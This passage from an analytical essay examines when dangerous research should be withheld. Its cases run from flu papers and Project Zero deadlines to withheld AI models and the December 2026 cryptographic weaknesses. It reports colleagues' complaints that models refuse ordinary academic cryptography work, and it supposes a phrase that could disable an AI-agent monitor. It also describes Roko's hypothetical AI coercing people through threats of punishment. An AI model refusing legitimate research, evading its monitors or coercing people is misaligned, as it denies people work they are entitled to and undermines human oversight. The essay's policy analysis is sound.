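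It helps to start with a quick screening question. In the procedure that Atanda and colleagues designed for a RAND research centre, the lead researcher first decides whether a project is likely to produce hazardous information and, if not, skips the remaining questions on the first form. Projects that continue get a score from one to five for probability and another for impact. The two scores together determine whether the team may proceed freely, must limit what it publishes, or should stop. The team repeats the assessment at the end of the project, when it knows what it has found. Small groups could also share a committee, and the Partnership on AI has proposed a common pool of experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

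More reviewers also mean more people who could leak the details, so for the most dangerous findings the committee should first review a description of the danger, and see the details only if that isn't enough.

### When a public log gives the secret away

Navaie argues that publishing that a restriction exists, with a basic reason, lets people audit the decision without defeating the restriction. This is true if the danger lies in the details, but for an attention hazard, even that notice may draw people to the dangerous idea.

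Google has some experience with such a log. In July 2025 its Project Zero team, which looks for serious flaws in widely used software, began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker. The announcement lists the maker, the product and the deadline for publishing the details. Willis (2025) explained that many companies build products from other companies' components and need to know that a repair is coming so that they can pass it on. He called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint" and argued that it would not help attackers, since everybody knows that complex software has flaws.

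Disclosing that someone has found a flaw in a telephone's operating system reveals very little to an attacker who is already certain that it contains undiscovered flaws. The same disclosure about an obscure program can reveal much more. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a single phrase could switch off the program that monitors AI agents, and doesn't bother to look for one. A log entry showing that a committee has withheld such a phrase raises his estimate to nearly 100%, which makes the search about ten times as promising. The review date may also suggest how long he has, and the committee members' specialities may suggest where to look. If he has an AI model that can search for weaknesses, he needs to know little more than which program to target.

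A committee can reduce this risk by describing the withheld material in broad terms, or by publishing its entries in batches every few months so that nobody can match them to particular projects. In the worst cases, it could give the entry to an outside auditor and publish it only after the repair. Each of these measures makes the committee harder to challenge, so it should have to explain to the auditor why an ordinary entry would be dangerous.

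### Deadlines in software security

Software security researchers have more practice with partial secrecy than almost anyone else. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public later, usually by an agreed date. They typically withhold the technical details from everyone except the maker for weeks or months.

The date matters because the maker may prefer to wait. Before Google's researchers formed Project Zero, they let makers choose when to publish. Project Zero (2019) recalls in its FAQ that many repairs took more than six months and some never came. It therefore gave makers 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not they had finished. Of the 2,131 flaws it had handled under this rule by July 2025, 95 became public without a repair. Over seven years, one company became 40% faster at responding. It might have improved anyway, but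 the deadline plausibly helped. The deadline also ends the silence without anyone having to win an argument about whether it should end.

Project Zero also argued that publishing the few unrepaired flaws gave attackers little help. It said a typical report described only one of several flaws needed for an attack, and anyone skilled enough to find and combine the others could have used a different flaw in its place. Project Zero has an interest in that conclusion, and the evidence discussed earlier suggests that wider disclosure does make attacks happen sooner, though it may not increase their number.

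AI has led Project Zero to keep flaws secret for less time, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers have similar tools and can also work out a flaw from its repair almost immediately. From February 2027, Project Zero will publish flaws 60 days after reporting them, and from January 2028 it will publish them after 30 days, whether or not the maker has repaired them.

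Secrecy protects people less when attackers are likely to find the flaw by themselves, so the pressure to repair it matters more. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding the flaw each month, they have about a 3% chance of finding it during a 90-day silence. If the monthly chance is 20%, they will find it during those 90 days about half the time, while users think they are safe.

Makers replied that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. Companies might also rush to fix flaws that had deadlines and neglect worse ones, or give up on deadlines they could never meet. Project Zero chose to shorten the period in stages partly for these reasons.

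Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change three days later. From January 2027, the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90 for all. Its researchers are seeing two parties independently find the same flaw more often, so they no longer expect a flaw to stay private for months.

Silvanovich thinks severity is a poor basis for a deadline because it doesn't affect how soon attackers will find a flaw, but Anthropic gives the most severe flaws the shortest deadline. In the earlier formula, severity increases both the harm from publishing before a repair and the harm from letting the maker delay, so it doesn't clearly favour a shorter or longer deadline. Anthropic also waits 30 days after a repair before giving full details, so that users can install it. Project Zero has abandoned this extra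 wait, arguing that attackers can read the repair anyway.

Project Zero and Anthropic both allow exceptions. Project Zero kept the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown private for 216 days because they affected so many machines. Its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists only five exceptions in 12 years, all publicly recorded. Anthropic will negotiate a longer period for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards that many products share. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding in December 2026 may test the limits of such an exception.

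Coordinated disclosure requires somebody to tell. As the Partnership on AI points out, there is usually no such person when an AI system can do something harmful. A researcher who finds a way to make convincing fake videos has found a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can repair. She could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and advertising for them would reveal the discovery. Biologists often have the same problem.

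### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. That year, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

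The American government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them privately. On Navaie's ladder, this combines redaction with controlled access.

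The plan failed largely because nobody could run the system of controlled access. Someone would have had to decide which flu researchers and health officials worldwide qualified, while complying with laws on exports and public records. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that the papers should be published in full after a delay.

The board reconsidered in March, after both teams had revised their papers. Fouchier's new version made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, though early reports had led people to expect that they had. Members also heard more about how the results might help health officials to recognise dangerous strains in birds. They voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Michael Osterholm,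 a member who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

The journals withheld the methods from the public for about half a year, then published them in full. Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack, but this is weak evidence about whether the board's initial fear was reasonable. If publication had created a 0.2% chance of an attack each year, there would still have been a 97% chance of 14 years without one. The general fear of misuse has some basis. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Zawahiri started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical literature, and his group set up a crude laboratory guided by published articles.

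The board's reversal was defensible because the board had new facts, but it showed that the board had made its decisions in the wrong order. The first recommendation assumed a system for vetting readers that didn't exist. Anyone who proposes controlled access should be able to say who will check the applicants and how long that will take.

### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at California's public health department reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against it. *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the researchers intended to withhold until there was a treatment.

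This looks close to an ideal way to withhold hazardous information. The researchers held back one item, told readers so, explained why, and named a condition for releasing it. They had also consulted government agencies. Doctors could still learn that the toxin existed.

But the reason turned out to be mistaken. Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration published the genome about a year later, and in 2015 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Other laboratories could not have discovered this from the 2013 papers alone, because they needed the strain or the sequence.

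Arnon's group may still have been right to wait, since they didn't know that a treatment existed. The case shows why controlled access is often better than delay alone. Only people who have what they need to test an antitoxin can meet a condition such as "until there is an antitoxin", and they may also find that the danger was never as great as it seemed. If Arnon's group had given the strain to several independent laboratories at the start, the secrecy might have lasted weeks.

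Other biologists have published against their colleagues' advice. The Partnership on AI cites a 2018 case in which a journal published a team's full account of how it had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, although microbiologists feared that this would help someone recreate smallpox.

### American rules since July 2026

In response to these disputes, the government has shifted its focus from publication to the research itself. In 2024 it issued a policy for overseeing dual-use research, whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. A new policy approved on 20 July 2026 has replaced it, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

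The new policy forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen or toxin new and more harmful properties. The earlier rules focused on a limited list of pathogens, but this policy starts from the possible consequences of the work (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). A Chinese report, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), describes seven forbidden categories, including making pathogens spread more easily, recreating extinct ones, and building "mirror life" (microbes made of mirror images of natural molecules). Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

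A federal board will review proposals that might fall into these categories. The policy was to be put into practice in mid-November, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre. The policy also restricts some research with foreign partners. It doesn't yet cover privately funded research, although officials are to consider how to extend it. The government chose to set up a group to monitor developments in biological research done with AI instead of banning funding for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

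A ban on funding aims to prevent research rather than withhold its results. When a journal redacts a paper, vetted readers can still see the result and an appeal can release it, but neither is possible if nobody does the experiment. For a virus that could start a pandemic, a ban may still be the right choice, because the experiment could cause an accident even if the researchers never published the results.

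It is hard to limit the ban to such cases. According to the Chinese report, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove both too lenient and too strict in practice. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remained on hold, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology expects the broad definitions to make it harder to respond to outbreaks. It is too early to know who is right.

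Journals also have less outside help than they did in 2012. Atanda and colleagues cite an argument that the government has rarely asked its advisory board for technical advice on difficult experiments, though it set up the board to give that advice, and that the board stopped offering such help after the influenza dispute.

### GPT-2 and what followed

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it let some outside researchers study the larger versions.

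By the final release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had also published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. So even people with modest resources could reproduce the model within about six months of its announcement. A propagandist could have used the students' copy while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

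People later used language models for spam, fraud and propaganda, but mostly models much better than GPT-2. OpenAI had correctly predicted the kind of harm but overestimated how much GPT-2 would add to it. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the announcement drew attention to what the model could do. Delaying the model's release gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise its text, and inconvenienced other scientists relatively little.

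Instead of releasing its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI let customers send it requests over the internet from 2020. This arrangement allows a developer to watch for misuse and cut off abusers, which is impossible once people have their own copies. It also allows the developer to charge for every request. A safety policy that serves the developer's commercial interests so well needs outside checking, even if the people who wrote it were sincere.

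After the GPT-2 dispute, the Partnership on AI consulted researchers and published six recommendations in 2021. It asked individual researchers to disclose more about their work in their papers and to make it normal to discuss its consequences. It said heads of research should review those consequences early in a project and praise people who point out bad ones. It also asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that raise serious risks.

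These recommendations are mostly about noticing a hazard, and researchers must still choose a response. The Partnership on AI's supporting material describes the options more fully. A team can release weaker versions first (as OpenAI did), set a date in advance, or wait for an event, such as news that a rival is about to publish something similar. A team is easier to hold to a date, since an event may never happen. According to the material, a competitor can also overtake a careful team, for example by launching the same kind of system while the team is still working on safeguards.

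The recommendation to discuss bad consequences carries its own risk, because a published list of ways to misuse a system could give someone ideas. The Partnership on AI raises the possibility of asking authors to submit the discussion privately with their paper. Reviewers would still make authors think about the consequences, but outsiders couldn't correct what they wrote.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

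By April 2026, restricting AI models had become common enough for *TIME* to publish an article headed "'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal". In its notice of the article, CSET (2026), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind as examples of models that companies had restricted over fears of cyberattacks and biological misuse.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, but only about two months later, in June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This amounts to redaction because the public got most of the model's abilities without some of the most dangerous ones.

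The fear had a real basis. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence for it in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. By November, Silvanovich was treating fast, AI-assisted attackers as a normal part of the threat, so restricting one company's model can only have delayed such attackers for a limited time.

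That time was useful mainly to the people with access. Controlled access always favours some defenders over others, and in this case the company that owned the model chose which ones. A maintainer of a small free program, or a hospital in a country that Anthropic left out, faced the same attackers in June without the same chance to prepare. An independent committee like the one Navaie proposes could at least have asked whether the company chose based on risk or on its existing relationships.

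### A proposal for states to review AI research

All the AI restrictions so far were voluntary. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways governments could check that countries were keeping an agreement to stop developing superintelligent AI until it was safe. One is to make researchers in sensitive areas submit their results to inspectors before publishing them. The inspectors, perhaps with automated screening, would check that the work was not forbidden.

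No government has adopted the proposed agreement. If one did, banned results would stay hidden from the public while the agreement lasted. Scher leaves open which research countries should ban and warns that some of the 28 methods may prove undesirable.

He offers two American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, no matter who comes up with it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of a patent application that could endanger national security. The second law is the better model for AI, because officials have to act on a particular invention and renew the order every year, and the inventor can appeal and claim compensation. A rule that made whole areas of AI research secret by default would cover thousands of harmless results, and people who wanted to challenge it might break the law by explaining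 why.

Review before publication would also miss anyone who didn't intend to publish. Scher cites an estimate that developers used less computing power than eight advanced chips provide to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models. Inspectors could hardly find every group with that much equipment. Review would still deprive secret projects of other people's discoveries, which may be most of its value.

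The inspectors are a further problem. Scher expects the countries to distrust each other and suggests that representatives of several of them might staff the inspecting body. A researcher who submitted a dangerous method would then be showing it to people who work for rival governments. Automated screening could reduce that exposure if the inspectors saw only whether a paper broke the rules. But a human inspector would still have to read the papers that a machine couldn't classify.

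## A worked case: the cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

No government inspects AI research in the way Scher proposes, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of an important discovery after consulting the US government. They had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves that a message or website is genuine. The companies told the public that the weaknesses existed, but not what they were. The dispute over whether they should have withheld the details, and whether AI companies should look for such weaknesses at all, was still developing on 8 December.

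### From July to December

In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in a competition held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American standards for cryptography, and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸.

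The other attack was on a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere to encrypt data. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and the shortened version uses seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it is impossible in practice because the attacker must first get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to government and industry, and then published papers on both attacks, with working code for the one on HAWK. It also asked how researchers should respond if a model found weaknesses with immediate real-world effects.

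On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), and CISA, which protects civilian networks, said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses are unrelated to papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind several newer cryptographic schemes.

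### Why the advice could be public

The government responded by urging people to adopt post-quantum cryptography sooner. Much of today's cryptography relies on problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but would take far too long to recover them from the product. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that researchers believe even quantum computers couldn't solve quickly. It runs on ordinary computers, often the ones people already have.

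People can replace weak cryptography without knowing how to break it, and in this case the replacement already existed. NIST had published its first post-quantum standards, and the NSA already wanted new national security systems to support such methods by 2027 and older systems to be gone by 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards. The government could therefore tell everyone to speed up the switch it had already told them to make, without explaining the attack. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) compares the switch to replacing every lock in a city while people go on using it.

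### The path to harm

The companies did not describe exactly how someone would use the weaknesses, but a foreign intelligence service that learned the method could plausibly read private messages, or forge a signature so that a malicious software update looked genuine. According to the NSA (2026), adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Almost anyone who uses the internet could be a victim.

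Secrecy may be justified even when there is no immediate threat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. An attack that needs too much computing power today may become practical once other people improve it, as the research on AES shows on a small scale. Replacing cryptography also takes years, and some devices contain algorithms that their owners can't easily update. Publishing this method could therefore do harm for much longer than publishing an ordinary software flaw.

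The companies' conduct also suggests that they were worried about misuse. Anthropic published impressive attacks in July that endangered nobody, but in December it withheld attacks that would have brought it far more attention from mathematicians. A company can also gain prestige by announcing a discovery that nobody can examine, as Millidge warned. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid.

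### What defenders can do without the method

The NSA advised organisations to list where they use vulnerable cryptography, replace the parts that are hardest to update first, and buy equipment that can accept new algorithms. None of this requires knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

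But defenders also need to know what to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST's short statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the replacement, which would cost more and could take important systems down.

Meanwhile, people are guessing what the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect both main methods of securing websites, RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred that the discovery might be a way to attack common elliptic curves without a quantum computer.

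Attackers can read the same clues, so keeping the algorithms' names secret now protects less than it did. Different parts of the discovery therefore need separate judgements.

| What the companies withheld | Value to defenders | Value to attackers | Case for withholding it from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Small for most, since they can already switch to the new standards | Very large | Strong |
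| Which algorithms are weak | Large, because it shows what to replace first | Moderate, but public clues already point to some | Weak |
| The rough cost of an attack | Large, because it shows how urgent the change is | Moderate, because it shows whether an attack is worth attempting | Mixed |
| The dates of discovery | Small, but they would show whether the companies reported promptly | Small, but they might show how capable a model has to be | Mixed |

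An independent reviewer could check the dates, for example, without publishing them. Keeping the method secret also prevents outside cryptographers from confirming that the new standards are free of the same weakness. Organisations worldwide are moving their data to those standards partly on the word of the few people who have seen the attack.

### How soon others would find the weaknesses

The strongest evidence about whether others could find the weaknesses without being told is that two companies found weaknesses separately within months. This would be surprising if finding them took rare luck or one brilliant person.

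Suppose an observer initially considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for laboratories with such models. After seeing two out of two succeed, she should expect about 75% of similar laboratories to succeed. This figure is probably too high, because the two companies use similar methods and draw on the same published mathematics, and the public might never have heard about laboratories that tried and failed. The companies also didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

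The main question is how soon someone else will have an equally capable model. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a prediction that Chinese models with downloadable weights will make such discoveries six to nine months after the leading American laboratories, but thinks 12 months is more likely. These are guesses, and a model's general ability may not predict its skill at breaking codes.

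Counting from December 2026, guesses about when somebody else could find the weaknesses range from March to December 2027. A discovery in March could come before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished protecting even their own systems. Even in December, many hospitals and power companies would probably still be using the old cryptography. Secrecy therefore gives defenders valuable time to start protecting their systems, but probably not enough to finish.

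### Who reviewed the decision, and when it ends

Several outsiders have checked parts of the companies' account, which is far more review than most refusals get. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The NSA briefed its British counterparts, and Cloudflare also received a briefing.

But no independent body is known to have reviewed what the public should learn. The NSA has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes and can benefit from weaknesses that others don't know about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. As he understands it, the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy, and risk losing access to the most important news in their field if they speak. This makes it hard for informed experts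 to disagree in public.

Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for it. That would help, since NIST is responsible for civilian standards and isn't a codebreaking agency. A committee like the one Navaie proposes could go further by naming the people who approved each restriction and allowing appeals.

The companies gave no date for publishing the method or reconsidering their decision to withhold it. They could wait until most important systems have switched to the new standards, but anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still use the method to read them. The companies could still promise to review the decision in July 2027, after their own migration, and every six months from then on. NIST is preparing a faster timetable for retiring the old standards, which could provide a later date for publication.

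### The request to stop looking

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration also asked the laboratories to pause their work on the mathematics that could break encryption, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. According to the two anonymous sources in the Reuters report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all paused such work, and Google's stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

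The sources also said the NSA was considering rules for future work. People in the AI industry would need security clearances to do sensitive cryptography research, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and commercial users would be less able to look for weaknesses. It is unclear whether the rules would be compulsory. The government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to see it.

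On 8 December, the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The NSA could believe that it isn't slowing technology in general and still have asked for a pause in one field.

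Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose a weakness carefully when it threatens systems in use and people need time to respond, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop their adversaries.

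Goldwasser discloses in her article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but readers can assess her argument without trusting her. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval and described testing their models' code-breaking abilities as best practice, but did not mention a pause.

The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist. Mowshowitz thinks stopping the three leading laboratories could gain between a few months and a year or two. He supports letting the government decide, as does OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But Mowshowitz also points out that the laboratories are still training more capable models. Anyone who stole one could use it to do the research, and defenders would no longer know what was about to break.

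Suppose American laboratories would find another weakness in January, and a hostile government would find it in July. If the laboratories keep looking, and spies have a 10% chance of stealing the result at once, defenders have a 90% chance of a six-month head start. If the laboratories pause, the hostile government finds the weakness first and has no reason to tell anyone. A pause makes sense only if theft is very likely, or if defenders could do little with the warning.

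Defenders could make good use of a warning about the new standards. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before a model weakened it in 60 hours. During an earlier NIST competition, researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. If one of the standards that organizations are now adopting has a similar flaw, finding it before the change would be far cheaper than finding it after. And if the laboratories have stopped looking for flaws, a year without bad news is only weak evidence that the standards are sound.

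### Limits on other people's research

Anthropic also announced new limits on its customers on 8 December. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* states that the aim is to prevent new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) quotes the details. Customers may not use Claude to develop such attacks or to solve the mathematical problems that the cryptography relies on. The limits cover attacks on today's standards and their post-quantum replacements, and apply even to customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. They aren't meant to stop people from adding encryption to an app or finding bugs in cryptographic code.

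Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards might block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. It expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. Very few people do research in cryptography, so even that small share could include much of their work. If one session in 10,000 involved such research, blocking 0.006% of all sessions could stop up to 60% of those research sessions.

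Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, considers the safety concerns legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would be a catastrophe for public research. Engineers need capable models to understand the new weaknesses, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers won't get. Some academics would move abroad, and others would join AI companies and do their work in secret. He fears that independent research in cryptography could eventually end, an outcome the NSA has sought at various times for half a century.

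So far his evidence is mostly what colleagues have told him. Some say models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks ago. His longer-term predictions may be too gloomy, especially if Anthropic narrows its rules. But he is right that the restrictions could hinder the people who have to repair the damage.

The stated reason for withholding the discovery is that publishing the method would help attackers before defenders have replaced the old cryptography. The same reason supports some limits on what customers can do with Anthropic's model, because keeping an attack secret would achieve little if anyone could use the model to find it again.

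The same reason doesn't justify stopping the companies' own research, which can be kept as secret as its results. The fear of theft is a separate reason, but it justifies better security and smaller teams before it justifies a halt. Neither reason justifies keeping vetted cryptographers from testing the new standards with the best models. The cryptographers could agree to tell NIST and a standard's designers about any weakness first and publish it by a set date, much as Anthropic did with HAWK.

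## Refusals to discuss in the AI safety community

Government specialists have confirmed that the cryptographic weaknesses are real, but people in AI safety have more often refused to discuss matters whose danger outsiders could not confirm. Five cases are well enough documented to judge: a frightening argument on a forum, a research institute's secrecy, a reluctance to propose slowing AI, a dispute about extreme suffering, and companies that hold back findings. These cases came to light because somebody complained, leaked information or drew attention to them. Successful refusals leave little trace, so five selected cases can't show how common taboo avoidance is.

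### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a possible future AI that is far more intelligent than people and tries to do as much good as it can. Because it could do more good the sooner it was built, Roko suggested that it might commit itself to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare money to reducing them. The AI would have most reason to target people who had thought about the possibility of this punishment, so reading the post would supposedly put the reader in danger. The argument is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, according to the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Roko's basilisk*. Roko meant it as a reason not to build such an AI.

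The argument requires an AI to influence people who lived before it existed. Roko relied on Yudkowsky's theory about agents that can predict each other. Suppose two exact copies of a player must each decide, without talking, whether to cooperate. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $15. Each player gets more by refusing, whatever the other does. But exact copies will make the same choice, so each will get either $10 or $1, and on Yudkowsky's theory they should cooperate. Roko applied this reasoning to threats. A person who could predict the AI exactly would know whether it was going to punish her, and would have a reason to obey it before anyone built it.

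This argument has several weak points. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change what they did and would only waste resources. The AI would do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out. A person would need to know the AI's reasoning in great detail to rule out such a bluff, and nobody does. An AI also gains nothing by threatening people who have firmly decided to ignore blackmail. LessWrong users generally rejected the argument when Roko posted it.

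Yudkowsky, who founded the site, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject for about five years. He said at the time that the post could cause nightmares, as Roko said the idea already had for one person at Yudkowsky's institute. He also said that people who thought about such blackmailers in enough detail might give them a motive to act. In 2014, Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that somebody might find one that worked and saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He also admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish.

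The ban made the argument famous. RationalWiki, a website that criticises what its editors consider pseudoscience, became the main source on the affair. The editors inferred from the deletion that LessWrong users believed Roko. RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so journalists who looked up LessWrong found the story and repeated it, according to *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022). In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". LessWrong users couldn't easily correct these accounts on their own site. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of a webcomic that mentioned the basilisk, one user wrote that Yudkowsky should have treated Roko's post as "a teaching moment".

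A rough calculation shows why a public ban was risky, even without hindsight. Suppose 5,000 people would have read Roko's post if it had stayed up, and deleting it cut this to 1,000. If there was a 1% chance that the ban would lead to a story with a million readers, it added 10,000 expected readers and removed only 4,000. Yudkowsky could have reduced that chance by removing the post quietly and writing to Roko in private.

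Yudkowsky probably refused to discuss Roko's post to prevent harm. He immediately explained how the idea could hurt people, and he wanted to protect the site's readers. There is some doubt about his motive, because deleting the post also removed criticism of his own proposal for what an advanced AI should value.

However, the belief behind the refusal was poorly supported. Yudkowsky argued that the probability of the danger didn't matter because the idea had no benefits, but a forum could use that rule to remove almost any frightening speculation. Discussion did have a benefit, because frightened readers needed to hear why the argument fails, and the ban covered rebuttals too. The supposed danger was also to the reader, so a warning would have let people choose for themselves. Once other sites had described the argument, the ban protected hardly anyone. It may have spared some people distress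 in the first few days, and nobody knows whether the post would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

### MIRI's private research

Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later applied similar caution to its own work. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that most research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

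Soares feared that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. He thought a discovery like interval arithmetic would be safe to publish. It calculates with an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number, which keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory, by contrast, cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the invention of programs that can. Soares did not know which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and thought that working out what an idea would lead to could take years.

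Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. Writing papers took time, and he thought MIRI's early ideas were too confused to help many outsiders. He also reported that researchers held back from promising thoughts when they first had to consider whether each one was safe to publish. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This is an epistemic reason for privacy, because the aim was to improve the researchers' thinking. The evidence for it came from their own impressions, including Soares's.

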